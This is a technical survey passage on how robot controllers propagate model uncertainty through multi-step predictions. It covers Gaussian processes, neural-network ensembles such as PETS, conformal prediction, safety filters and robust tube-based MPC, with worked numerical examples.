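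To illustrate the size of the problem with invented numbers, suppose the state starts at 10, $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there is no noise. The gain is above 1 in 31 per cent of cases. After 20 steps, the mean path has fallen to 3.6, but a gain one standard deviation above average takes the state to 26.5, and a gain one standard deviation below average takes it to 0.4.

| Method | Predicted standard deviation | Upper margin at two standard deviations | True share of runs above it |
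|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation, independent steps | 1.7 | 7.0 | 37% |
| Linearisation, full covariance | 7.5 | 18.7 | 21% |

The full covariance helps, but the risk is still nine times the nominal 2.3 per cent. The remaining error comes from the tangent approximation and the assumed Gaussian shape, because the true distribution has a long tail on one side. Function sampling handles this case easily because the unknown gain is a single weight on a single basis function, and each sampled system runs with the gain drawn for it. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the independence assumption "can severely deteriorate" the estimated uncertainty, depending on what makes the system uncertain. The gain example shows that restoring the correlations is not always enough.

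### Smaller steps, more false confidence

In a continuous-time model, the GP describes the state's rate of change, and a numerical solver advances the state in small steps of length $h$. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) show in *The Past Does Matter* that reducing $h$ under the independence assumption makes the variance estimate worse, even though smaller steps should make the prediction more accurate.

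Their simplest example is $\dot x = -ax + b$, where $a$ is known and $b$ is an unknown constant with mean zero and variance $\beta$. Every trajectory settles at $b/a$, so the long-run variance is $\beta/a^2$. Euler's method, the simplest solver, computes each new state as $x_{n+1} = x_n + h(-ax_n + b)$. If each step treats $b$ as unrelated to the state, the variance settles at

$$\frac{\beta}{a^2}\cdot\frac{ah}{2-ah}.$$

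With $a = \beta = 1$, the correct value is 1. The recursion gives 0.33 for a step of 0.5, 0.05 for a step of 0.1 and 0.005 for a step of 0.01. Its value shrinks with the step size $h$ because one unit of time takes $1/h$ steps and each adds a variance of $h^2\beta$, for a total of about $h\beta$. As the steps get finer, the recursion averages out the unknown constant as if it were noise.

When Ridderbusch and colleagues replace Euler's method with the exact solution over each interval, the long-run variance is still too small, by a factor of $\tanh(ah/2)$, so Euler's method is not the cause. The same happens to a discrete-time GP that predicts from one measurement to the next, so they think earlier work with moment matching has probably underestimated its uncertainty. They note that a shorter measurement interval usually means more data, which reduces the model uncertainty and may partly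 hide the error.

Their solver, PULL (propagating uncertainty through local linearization), replaces the GP near each predicted mean with a straight line that has a known slope $a_n$ and an uncertain intercept $b_n$. The Euler version updates the variance by

$$\Sigma_{n+1} = (1 + a_n h)^2\,\Sigma_n + h^2 s^2(m_n) + 2h(1 + a_n h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_n, b_n).$$

Earlier methods omit the last term. Computing it requires the GP's covariance between the current mean and every earlier mean, so the total computation again grows with the square of the number of steps. Ridderbusch and colleagues suggest dropping old terms, because the influence of early errors on the state fades in a stable system, and the path of an unstable system soon reaches places where the function's values are nearly unrelated to its earlier ones. They leave open whether discrete-time GPs allow a similar approximation, although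 Hewing and colleagues' double sum is nearly the same calculation.

The main test used the equation $\dot x = x\cos x$ and a GP with nine data points. For comparison, the researchers sampled 5,000 functions and started each from 150 initial states. PULL slightly underestimated the sampled spread but matched it closely. The standard moment-matching method differed substantially, and its error grew when they reduced the step size. Like other methods that use a single Gaussian, PULL cannot represent separate groups of trajectories. Near the unstable resting point at zero, the sampled trajectories split towards $\pi/2$ and $-\pi/2$ (the paper prints $\pi/4$), and PULL follows only one group. Its variance rises sharply at first, which could at least prompt a check with samples. These results cover only systems with one state variable.

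The error also occurs in neural networks that generate robot commands. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of actions in $T$ small steps. An existing method, BayesDiff, propagates uncertainty about the network's weights through those steps but treats the weights as uncorrelated with the partly formed actions. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that BayesDiff's total variance is therefore at most a constant divided by $T$. Tracking the full covariance among the actions does not help, because the missing covariance is between the actions and the weights. When that covariance is included, the bound no longer shrinks as $T$ grows.

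Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues measured variance on three simulated manipulation tasks by sampling weights and keeping them fixed. BayesDiff recovered only 6 to 23 per cent of this variance, while their corrected method came within 0.2 per cent of it. BayesDiff also ranked at most 40 per cent of the most and least uncertain observations correctly, against 77 to 93 per cent for the corrected method. Multiplying BayesDiff's variances by a constant would not fix this ranking. The comparison tests only the propagation, because both methods and the sampled reference use the same approximate distribution over weights.

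### When the assumption exaggerates the uncertainty

Persistent errors can also partly cancel. If 0.95 is replaced with −0.95 in the first example, the state changes sign at nearly every step, so a constant offset that pushes it outwards at one step pushes it back at the next. The offset then contributes a variance of only 0.11 after 20 steps, while the standard method still assigns it 8.9. The true standard deviation is 3.0 and the predicted one is 4.2, so a margin meant to allow 2.3 per cent violations allows about 0.25 per cent.

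For a general multiplier $c$ between −1 and 1, the long-run variance due to a constant offset is $(1+c)/(1-c)$ times what the independence assumption gives. This ratio is 39 for $c = 0.95$, 1 for $c = 0$ and 1/39 for $c = -0.95$. Feedback changes $c$ and therefore the size of the error. The formula for Euler's method has the same turning point, at $ah = 1$. Above this value, each step overshoots the resting point, the factor $ah/(2-ah)$ exceeds 1, and the omitted covariance term is negative.

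A GP can also produce opposing errors without any overshoot in the dynamics. In the slip model with a single measurement at $z = 0$, the posterior errors at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$ have a correlation of −0.30. The measurement nearly fixes the slip at $z = 0$, so a function that rises more steeply than predicted there will be above the prediction on one side and below it on the other. If a robot visits both places, the sum of the two errors has a variance of 0.93, compared with 1.33 under the independence assumption.

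An overestimate of this kind makes the controller too cautious but does not move the robot closer to the ditch. A designer cannot count on getting an overestimate, because whether the predicted spread is too wide or too narrow depends on the signs of the off-diagonal entries, which the block-diagonal calculation never computes.

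## Neural network ensembles with sampled trajectories

A planner can train several complete models that all fit the data and simulate each one separately, instead of drawing random functions from a GP. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) does this with neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) chose networks because GPs become slow on large data sets and their usual kernels assume smooth dynamics, an assumption that fails when a foot hits the ground and abruptly changes a robot's motion. Networks, however, overfit small data sets and then predict poorly over long horizons.

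### How PETS plans

PETS trains five networks. Each takes the state and the control input and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the change in every state variable. For one variable with observed change $y$, training minimises the sum over the data of

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

The first term penalizes a small variance where the network's errors are large, and the second penalizes a large variance everywhere. If the typical squared error near some input is 0.04, the sum is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, so each network learns the size of the process noise. Differences between the networks' predictions indicate model uncertainty. Each network trains on its own sample of the data, drawn at random with replacement, so some transitions are repeated and about 37 per cent are left out. The predictions are similar near the data and tend to differ far from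 it.

This objective doesn't constrain the variance away from the data. Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded there, so they bounded it between the lowest and highest values found in training. A GP doesn't need these bounds because its variance returns to its prior value away from the data.

To evaluate a sequence of inputs, PETS starts 20 particles, or simulated copies of the robot, at the measured state. At each step, it samples each particle's next state from the Gaussian that one of the networks predicts. The sequence's score is its total reward, averaged over the particles. PETS searches for a good sequence with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones near them, and repeats. Like any MPC method, it replans at every control step. After each trial, it retrains the networks on all the data.

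### Changing networks or keeping one

Chua and colleagues describe two ways to assign networks to particles. TS1 assigns each particle a random network at every step, which redraws the model error each time. TS∞ keeps the same network for each particle to the end of the horizon, so the model error persists, which fits the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time.

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ makes a large difference in the one-dimensional system with a constant offset. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and five networks have learned everything correctly except the offset, which they estimate as −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41 (variance 1). With many particles, TS1 predicts a standard deviation of 4.2 after 20 steps, the same underestimate that the independence assumption produces. TS∞ correctly predicts 13.2. It also separates the two sources of uncertainty. The average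 variance among particles that share a network is 8.9 and comes from the noise, while the variance between the networks' averages is 164.6 and comes from not knowing the offset.

An ensemble of five networks can have the right standard deviation and still estimate the probability of rare events poorly. In this example, the TS∞ particles form five groups, and the outermost is centred at 18.1. If the offset is Gaussian, 2.3 per cent of runs end above 26.3, but the ensemble gives a probability of 0.06 per cent. Using only 20 particles adds a sampling error, since an event with a probability of 5 per cent has about a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. Such errors matter far more for a chance constraint than for an average reward.

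*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that sampling networks during a simulated run gives more variance than the real environment has. The two criticisms are compatible. A real robot has one fixed offset, so its repeated runs differ only through noise, with a variance of 8.9 in the example, whereas TS1 gives 17.9. The paper's method, Infoprop, is meant to produce simulated runs that resemble the robot's real ones, for training a policy. It therefore removes the model uncertainty from the simulated states and ends a run when model error has corrupted it too much. A safety margin, however, has to cover every offset the robot might have, so it needs the larger spread of TS∞.

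### Four simulated tasks, scored on reward

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the cart-pole swing-up, reaching and pushing with a seven-joint arm, and running with the half-cheetah, a simulated figure with 17 state variables. On every task, PETS needed at most 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a model-free method that learns a policy from rewards without predicting the dynamics. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than SAC, a more efficient model-free method. A GP with moment matching did slightly better on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the other tasks.

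They also varied the model and the propagation scheme separately. Shahid and Fleming (2025), in *HopCast*, list the resulting scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Networks with variance, mean only | Networks with variance, moment matching | Networks with variance, sampled trajectories | Networks without variance, sampled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 180 | 181 | 183 | 181 |
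| Pushing | −48 | −46 | −46 | −93 |
| Reaching | −44 | −45 | −43 | −96 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,700 | 200 | 7,100 | 3,950 |

Chua and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most and that advanced propagation seems to offer "only minor improvements". This fits the first three tasks, but on the half-cheetah, sampling scored 25 per cent more than propagating the mean, and moment matching failed almost completely. The list gives a single score for trajectory sampling, so it does not show whether keeping the same network helped.

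All these results come from simulations scored on reward. The planner had no state limits, and the comparison did not count violations. The learning curves plot the highest reward reached so far, so they do not show a bad trial that follows a good one. Averaging over particles can also lead the planner to choose a dangerous plan. A plan that earns 100 with nineteen particles and 0 with the twentieth averages 95, so PETS would choose it over a plan that earns 94 with all twenty.

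### Testing the intervals over hundreds of steps

A direct test of the predicted uncertainty counts how often the truth falls inside the stated intervals. Shahid and Fleming do this for nine intervals, with stated coverage $p_i$ from 10 to 90 per cent. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed coverage, the calibration error is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i=1}^{9} (\hat p_i - p_i)^2 .$$

A model has an error of 0.71 if its intervals contain only half as many outcomes as they should. The measure does not distinguish intervals that are too narrow from those that are too wide. A model can also score well with intervals too wide to be useful, so the average width is reported too.

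HopCast predicts the whole trajectory with a single network that outputs no variance, and it does not propagate uncertainty. A second model compares the present situation (the starting state, the current predicted state and the step number) with 2,000 stored situations from the training data. It draws 1,000 of the errors made in similar situations, and their quantiles give the prediction interval. Because these errors come from multi-step predictions, they already include any error accumulated since the start.

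Shahid and Fleming compared HopCast with three ways of using an ensemble. They used five simulated systems, including a predator–prey model and the chaotic Lorenz equations, each at three noise levels and with trajectories of 300 or 400 steps. The last column of the table below shows the average error converted into a typical gap between stated and observed coverage.

| Method | Average calibration error | Typical gap |
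|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 0.68 | 27 percentage points |
| Each network propagates its own mean | 0.21 | 15 percentage points |
| Sampled trajectories, each particle keeps its network | 0.075 | 9 percentage points |
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 percentage points |

Moment matching did worst, and its intervals were far too narrow. At every step, it fits one Gaussian to all the particles and draws new ones from it, which breaks the link between a particle and the network that produced it. The model error therefore no longer persists from step to step, which would explain the narrow intervals. But moment matching also discards the shape of the distribution, and the researchers tuned the number of networks separately for each method, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Comparing TS1 with TS∞ would have isolated it better, but they tested only TS∞, which keeps each particle with the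 same network.

HopCast had a lower calibration error than trajectory sampling in 10 of the 15 cases. On a model of a nerve cell, trajectory sampling was better at all three noise levels, with an error of 0.05 against HopCast's 0.32 in one case. On the predator–prey model, trajectory sampling had wide intervals and errors of 0.13 to 0.22, so the intervals were probably too wide.

The results only partly carry over to control, because none of the five systems had control inputs. HopCast works only up to the horizon and at the time step used in training, and the researchers tuned its interval widths by hand. When HopCast replaced the ensemble in PETS, it scored 7,170 on the half-cheetah and came within two points of the ensemble on the other three tasks, so any improvement in calibration barely showed in the reward. The researchers took the ensemble's scores from the 2018 paper instead of running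 it again.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces hand-tuning with a rule that works for any model, even an inaccurate one. It sorts the model's errors on $n$ examples not used in training by size and takes the $r$-th smallest, $S$, where $r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The interval from $S$ below the prediction to $S$ above it contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$ (*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, 2026). With 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, $r$ is 95. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is 95 per cent.

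The argument requires exchangeable data, but not a Gaussian distribution or a correct prior. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains informally that data are exchangeable if reordering the calibration and test examples does not change their joint distribution. However, the probability that an interval holds is an average over all situations. If a robot spends 90 per cent of its time on tarmac and 10 per cent on gravel, an interval that always holds on tarmac but holds only half the time on gravel has 95 per cent coverage.

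Successive steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before and errors accumulate when a model runs on its own predictions. One solution is to treat each whole trajectory as a single example. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, bound how far the true trajectory departs from the planned one over a distribution of planning problems, and tighten the constraints by that amount. A plan that meets the tightened constraints in the approximate model then succeeds on the true system with a prescribed probability. Persistent model error does not have to be handled separately, because each deviation already includes its accumulated effect.

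The guarantee applies to new runs that resemble the calibration runs, but a new controller can produce runs that don't. If the recorded runs come from a cautious driver and the new planner drives faster, the robot will meet states that are rare in the calibration data. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) corrects for this shift. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the error distributions of the calibration runs and the new runs, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. To keep 95 per cent coverage, the controller uses the quantile at level $0.95 + \delta$. A shift of 0.03 therefore requires the 98 per cent quantile, and no quantile can correct a shift larger than 0.05.

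It is hard to know $\delta$ before the new controller has driven. Other methods give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) plans with such weights, but its coverage still falls short by an amount that depends on the remaining shift. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such quantities are hard to evaluate, especially in high dimensions, which has held back practical use.

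Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the interval during operation. In its standard form, each miss widens the next interval and each hit narrows it slightly. It can adapt to an unanticipated change, but only after the change has produced misses, and a robot driving beside a ditch may fall in on the first miss.

### A walking robot and an audit of its model

Some of this work has reached real robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal D from recorded motion, without a physics simulator, and it walked on the real robot. They recorded about an hour of real walking, or 180,000 transitions. Their model has five output heads on one shared network, and the policy practised inside it for 100 steps (two seconds) at a time. Disagreement between the heads, $u$, reduces the reward:

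$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u .$$

Policies trained with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less exploited the model's errors and failed on the true dynamics. Those trained with 1 walked, and those trained with 2 or more mostly stood still. The uncertainty thus influences what the policy learns but does not limit what the robot does while the policy runs. During data collection, a separate rule kept the robot safe by rejecting any velocity command predicted to take it outside a rectangular boundary.

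Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured how well the disagreement in the released version of this model matches its errors. Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But an interval of one standard deviation, which should contain 68 per cent of outcomes, contained 4.6 per cent. To reach 68 per cent, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100. Because this factor grows along the prediction, a fixed $\lambda$ cannot compensate for it.

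Part of the cause is that the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at every step. The spread at step 100 therefore shows only how much the heads' predictions differ after one step from a shared history. When Singh fed each head its own predictions instead, as in TS∞, coverage rose to 33 per cent. The heads also share 89 per cent of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. In a test on Singh's models, five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated but still far too overconfident.

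The variance that each head predicts is not useful either. The released code trains it on the squared error of a random sample from the predicted Gaussian. The expected value of this error is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which, unlike the objective in PETS, is always smallest at $\sigma = 0$. Singh found that the predicted standard deviations were more than a thousand times smaller than the errors.

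Separate multipliers for each horizon brought coverage at one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of the target. At 100 steps, intervals of two standard deviations still covered only 84 per cent instead of 95. The audit is a single-author preprint based on 200 seconds of simulated walking, and the model may have trained on the same data. It still plausibly explains how a policy can walk despite such poor intervals: the penalty mainly has to identify the less reliable predictions, whereas a safety margin requires accurate estimates of how large their errors are.

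### Uncertainty inside the safety limits

Other recent systems do use uncertainty to decide which actions are safe. Many are safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace it if it looks dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) combines an ensemble with conformal prediction over whole trajectories in such a filter and includes work on hardware. The filter relies on a world model, a network that predicts future latent states, which are compressed descriptions of the robot's observations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. Conformal calibration can limit how often such a filter accepts a failure, but it cannot restore information missing from the latent state.

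Cao and Bansal (2026) note in *When World Models Lie* that an ensemble's disagreement can also stay small while its predictions depart from what the robot observes. Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. It uses adaptive conformal prediction to turn these errors into a set of possible states, and judges an action by the worst state in the set. They report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, in simulation and on hardware. Their coverage guarantee applies to the size of the set, but the robot's safety also depends on the learned function that rates the danger of each state.

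*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hard limits to a PETS-style planner. The planner checks every particle against a safety condition at every step and replaces inputs that violate it, so one bad particle rules out a plan. If it finds no acceptable sequence after a set number of attempts, it switches to a recovery mode that plans without the safety condition. The controller therefore always has an input to apply, but it drops the limits when it has the most trouble meeting them.

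Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, go further and prove a result about an ensemble. Their filter, UPSi, surrounds the predicted path with an ellipsoid at each future step, enlarged to cover linearisation error. Every ellipsoid must lie within the safety limits and within the region where the networks agree well enough. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly counts leaving the well-modelled region as a failure. The UPSi theorem states that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach, provided that the process noise is bounded, the networks do not underestimate it, and their predictions have no bias inside the region of agreement.

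The last assumption removes persistent model error from the calculation, so only process noise accumulates. UPSi measures agreement as the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the disagreement. In the system with a constant offset, a noise variance of 1 and a disagreement of 0.1 give a ratio of 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. If the disagreement correctly reflects the uncertainty about the offset, however, the offset adds 16.5 to the variance after 20 steps, while the noise adds 8.9. Feedback would reduce both amounts, but a small one-step disagreement does not show that the bias is negligible over the horizon. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version of UPSi on standard benchmarks and report much safer exploration than with earlier neural network filters.

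## Controllers that bound every possible trajectory

The ellipsoids in UPSi contain the real robot only if the neural networks are unbiased wherever they agree. For GPs, a theorem replaces this assumption with a limit on how complicated the unknown function can be. With this theorem, a designer can prove that the robot stays within its limits however long it runs. Two controllers, one from 2018–2019 and one from 2025, have a full proof of this kind. Their designers tested both only in simulation and for both picked the theorem's key constant by hand instead of deriving it.

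### A band around the whole function

The theorem has the form

$$\Pr\big(|g(z)-\mu(z)| \le \beta\, s(z)\ \text{ for all } z\big) \ge p,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the GP's posterior mean and standard deviation. The single constant $\beta$ covers every input simultaneously, as a safety proof requires. The probability has a different meaning from the one in a chance constraint. A GP treats $g$ as a random function, whereas here $g$ is one fixed function and only the measurement noise is random. If $p = 0.95$ and engineers recorded many data sets from the same robot, the true slip would leave the band somewhere for at most 5 per cent of them.

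As long as the true function lies inside the band, the planner needs only the set of possible states at each step, not a probability distribution over them. The chance constraint then becomes a robust constraint, which must hold for every function inside the band.

A finite number of measurements cannot bound an arbitrary function, because it could take any value between the measured points. The theorem therefore assumes that $g$ belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of kernels, $g(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(z, z_i)$, possibly with infinitely many terms. The squared RKHS norm of such a function is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)$.

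The norm depends on how well the function matches the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel with $\lambda = \eta = 1$, the bell curve $e^{-z^2/2\tau^2}$ has norm $\tau/(2\tau^2-1)^{1/4}$. This is 1.00 for a curve as wide as the kernel ($\tau = 1$), 1.10 for $\tau = 0.8$ and 2.36 for $\tau = 0.71$. For $\tau = 0.7$ the norm is infinite, although that curve looks almost the same as the one for $\tau = 0.71$. A slip function that jumps at the border between tarmac and gravel also has an infinite norm, so the theorem does not apply to such ground.

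Early versions of the theorem calculated $\beta$ from the maximum information gain, which is the most that any data set of a given size could reveal about $g$. This quantity is hard to compute and makes the band very wide. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a term that depends only on the data actually collected. In the corrected form given in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, the constant is

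$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{\ln\det\Big(\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}K + \bar\sigma^2 I\Big) + 2\ln\frac{1}{1-p}}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \max\{1,\sigma^2\}.$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of $g$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in the GP's formulas. The real noise must be sub-Gaussian with constant $R$, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. The band holds for all data set sizes at once, even if earlier measurements influence where the robot goes next, as they do when a robot learns while it drives.

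In the slip model with a single measurement at $z = 0$, let $B = 2$, $p = 0.95$ and $R = \sigma$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The determinant is 11, so $\beta = 2 + \sqrt{2.40 + 5.99} = 4.90$. At $z = 1$, where the posterior standard deviation is 0.82, the band extends 4.0 to either side of the mean. A band this wide is useless, because under this kernel a function with norm at most 2 never exceeds 2 in absolute value. If the robot measures the slip at $z = 0$ a hundred times, $\beta$ rises to 5.59, but the standard deviation there falls to 0.03 and the band to 0.18 on either side. The theorem needs a fair amount of data near a point before it gives a useful band there.

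### Ellipsoids that cover every function in the band

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues propagate this band through several steps in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the possible states at each step by an ellipsoid with centre $m$ and shape matrix $Q$, the set of all $x$ with $(x-m)^\top Q^{-1}(x-m) \le 1$.

The calculation for one step begins with the tangent of the nominal model at the centre, which turns the ellipsoid into another with shape matrix $AQA^\top$, where $A$ holds the slopes. It then adds everything that the tangent and the GP's mean at the centre may have got wrong. If $r$ is the largest distance from the centre to any state in the ellipsoid, the error in each state variable is at most

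$$d = \beta s(\bar z) + L_g\, r + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\nabla f}\, r^2 .$$

The first term is the half-width of the band at the centre $\bar z$. The constant $L_g$ limits the slope of the unknown function, so the second term covers the change in slip between the centre and the edge. The third term covers the curvature of the nominal model through $L_{\nabla f}$, which limits how fast the model's slope can change.

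These errors form a box, and the method encloses the box in an ellipsoid with shape matrix $Q_d$. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the last step encloses the sum in a new one:

$$Q_+ = \Big(1+\frac{1}{c}\Big) AQA^\top + (1+c)\, Q_d, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(AQA^\top)}{\mathrm{tr}(Q_d)}} .$$

For example, suppose a robot drives along its path at 1 metre per second with time steps of 0.1 seconds. Its lateral error in metres and heading error in radians lie in a disc of radius 0.05 around zero. Let the band have a half-width of 0.01 for both variables, and let $L_g$ be 0.2. Then $d = 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.02$, and the curvature of the sine adds only about 0.0001. A disc around a square box has a radius $\sqrt{2}$ times the box's half-width, which is 0.028 here. With $c = 1.77$, the final formula gives a lateral half-width of 0.079 metres, so the bound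 on the lateral error grows from 5.0 to 7.9 cm in one step. The true worst case is 7.0 cm, so enclosing the shapes in ellipsoids accounts for almost a third of the growth.

The lateral error alone is easier to follow over several steps. The ellipsoid is then an interval, and if the nominal model leaves the position unchanged, its half-width grows as $r_+ = 1.2\,r + 1$ in centimetres. Starting from a known position, the half-width is 1.0 cm after one step, 2.2 cm after two and 26 cm after ten. If $\beta = 2$, the GP's standard deviation is 0.5 cm, and two standard deviations under the independence assumption come to only 3.2 cm after ten steps. A constant model error of 1 cm per step would move the robot 10 cm over the same ten steps. The interval's half-width is larger than that because it also allows for slip that may increase as the robot moves away from the centre.

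If feedback corrects half of any deviation at each step and the slip depends only on the robot's position, the recursion becomes $r_+ = 0.7\,r + 1$ and the half-width never exceeds 3.3 cm. Koller and colleagues therefore include a fixed linear feedback law in the prediction.

The recursion allows the model error to take any value within the band at each step, including the same value every time, so a persistent error cannot carry the robot outside the predicted set. But it also allows sequences of errors that no single function could produce, so the predicted set can be larger than necessary. In the earlier system $x_{k+1} = -0.95\,x_k + \theta$, without noise and with a constant offset $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the offset can have moved the state by at most 0.33 after 20 steps, because its effects at successive steps nearly cancel. The recursion gives a half-width of 12.8, which would be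 exact if the multiplier were 0.95 instead of −0.95.

The slope limit also adds excess width. It follows from the RKHS norm, and in the slip model a norm of 2 allows slopes of up to 2, which would at least triple the half-width at every step. Koller and colleagues also give a version that follows the slope of the GP's mean. It replaces $L_g$ with constants for the GP's mean and standard deviation, which the designer can compute because both functions are known.

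### A way back to a safe set

Every plan must also end in a terminal set, which Koller and colleagues call the safe set. They assume the designer already has this set and its backup controller. For a car, the backup controller might hold the car near the centre of its lane. The planner accepts a sequence of inputs only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside the safe set.

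The robot applies the first input, and the planner looks for a new plan from the state it reaches. If it finds none, the robot follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The old plan remains valid because the true function has not changed. The robot therefore stays safe if the optimiser fails at some step. This provides the main benefit of recursive feasibility, although Koller and colleagues do not show that the planning problem always has a solution.

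They prove that a robot starting in the safe set will meet all its limits at every future step, with a probability the designer chooses. They assume the system has no process noise. The GP can be trained on noisy measurements, but a gust of wind that pushes the robot would invalidate the ellipsoids.

Worst-case ellipsoids grow too quickly for long plans, but performance often depends on looking far ahead. A racing driver entering a bend needs to consider the speed at which the car will leave it, whereas an emergency stop takes much less time. The controller therefore jointly computes a short safety plan using the ellipsoids and a longer performance plan using approximate Gaussian predictions like those on the race cars. Only the first input has to be the same in both plans.

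A simpler design, which plans for performance first and then chooses the safe input closest to the planned one, can leave a system stuck. Koller and colleagues give the example of a system that moves along the integers, starts at 0 and must not enter the negative numbers. Position −1 has the lowest cost and +1 the next lowest. The performance plan is to step left, and the closest safe input is to stay put, so the system never moves. Planning for performance and safety together makes it step right.

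### Tests on a pendulum and a cart

In the first simulation, the controller had to learn the dynamics of an inverted pendulum without letting it fall. It chose measurements where the GP was uncertain, but only if a safe return was possible. With a one-step safety plan, it could move only one step outside the safe set and soon stopped gaining information. A four-step plan gave the best exploration. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe set, which made the controller too cautious, at least until it had gathered more data.

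The second simulation compared the method with a controller that used only approximate chance constraints. A cart had to carry an upright pendulum from −2 to 2.6 along a rail, with a limit at 3, and the pendulum was not allowed to hit the floor. Koller and colleagues repeated the eight-episode experiment six times, for 48 runs per setting. The safety plan in the table covers two steps. The costs are from the final episode, averaged over successful runs, and lower is better.

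| Steps in the performance plan | Chance constraints: failed runs | Chance constraints: cost | With safety plan: failed runs | With safety plan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The safety plan prevented every failure when combined with a long performance plan, and it raised the cost by only about 7 per cent. The cart also stayed safe with shorter performance plans, but it performed its task badly.

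The comparison does not show that the ellipsoids caused the difference in performance. The controller with chance constraints lacked both a safe set and a fallback plan, and Koller and colleagues attribute its failures to these gaps. When it planned five steps ahead, it did not account for the later consequences of its actions, and when it planned fifteen steps ahead, it often found no admissible plan and had no fallback. A third controller, with approximate Gaussian predictions, a terminal set and a fallback plan, might have performed equally well.

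Koller and colleagues also derived the backup controller from the true dynamics, which would not be available on a real robot. They considered the theoretical $\beta$ too conservative and fixed it at 2, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover the experiment. Even if the runs were independent, 48 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6 per cent.

### One number for the size of the tube

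The 2025 formulation replaces the ellipsoids with a tube of fixed shape, whose size is a single number $\delta$. It works in continuous time and allows a bounded disturbance such as wind. Before the robot starts, the designer looks for a contraction metric, which is a way of measuring the distance between the real state and the planned state, together with a feedback law that shrinks this distance at a rate of at least $\rho$. This must work for every slope that the unknown function could have. The size of the tube then follows

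$$\dot\delta = -(\rho - L_G)\,\delta + G_M\,\beta s(z) + E_M .$$

The constant $L_G$ limits the effect of the difference in $g$ between the real and planned states. $G_M$ converts the GP's error bound at the planned state $z$ into the new distance, and $E_M$ is the largest effect of the disturbance. Each constraint shrinks by a fixed multiple of $\delta$.

If $\rho$ is 1 per second, $L_G$ is 0.2 per second, model error pushes the robot off its plan at up to 4 cm per second and wind adds 2 cm per second, the tube grows towards a limit of $6/0.8 = 7.5$ cm. Where more data have reduced the model error to 1 cm per second, the limit is 3.75 cm. If $L_G$ exceeds $\rho$, the tube grows without limit. The planner handles $\delta$ as one extra variable, whereas an ellipsoid for a system with six state variables would need 21 numbers at every step. Including $\delta$ lets the planner choose a route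 through states where the model error is small.

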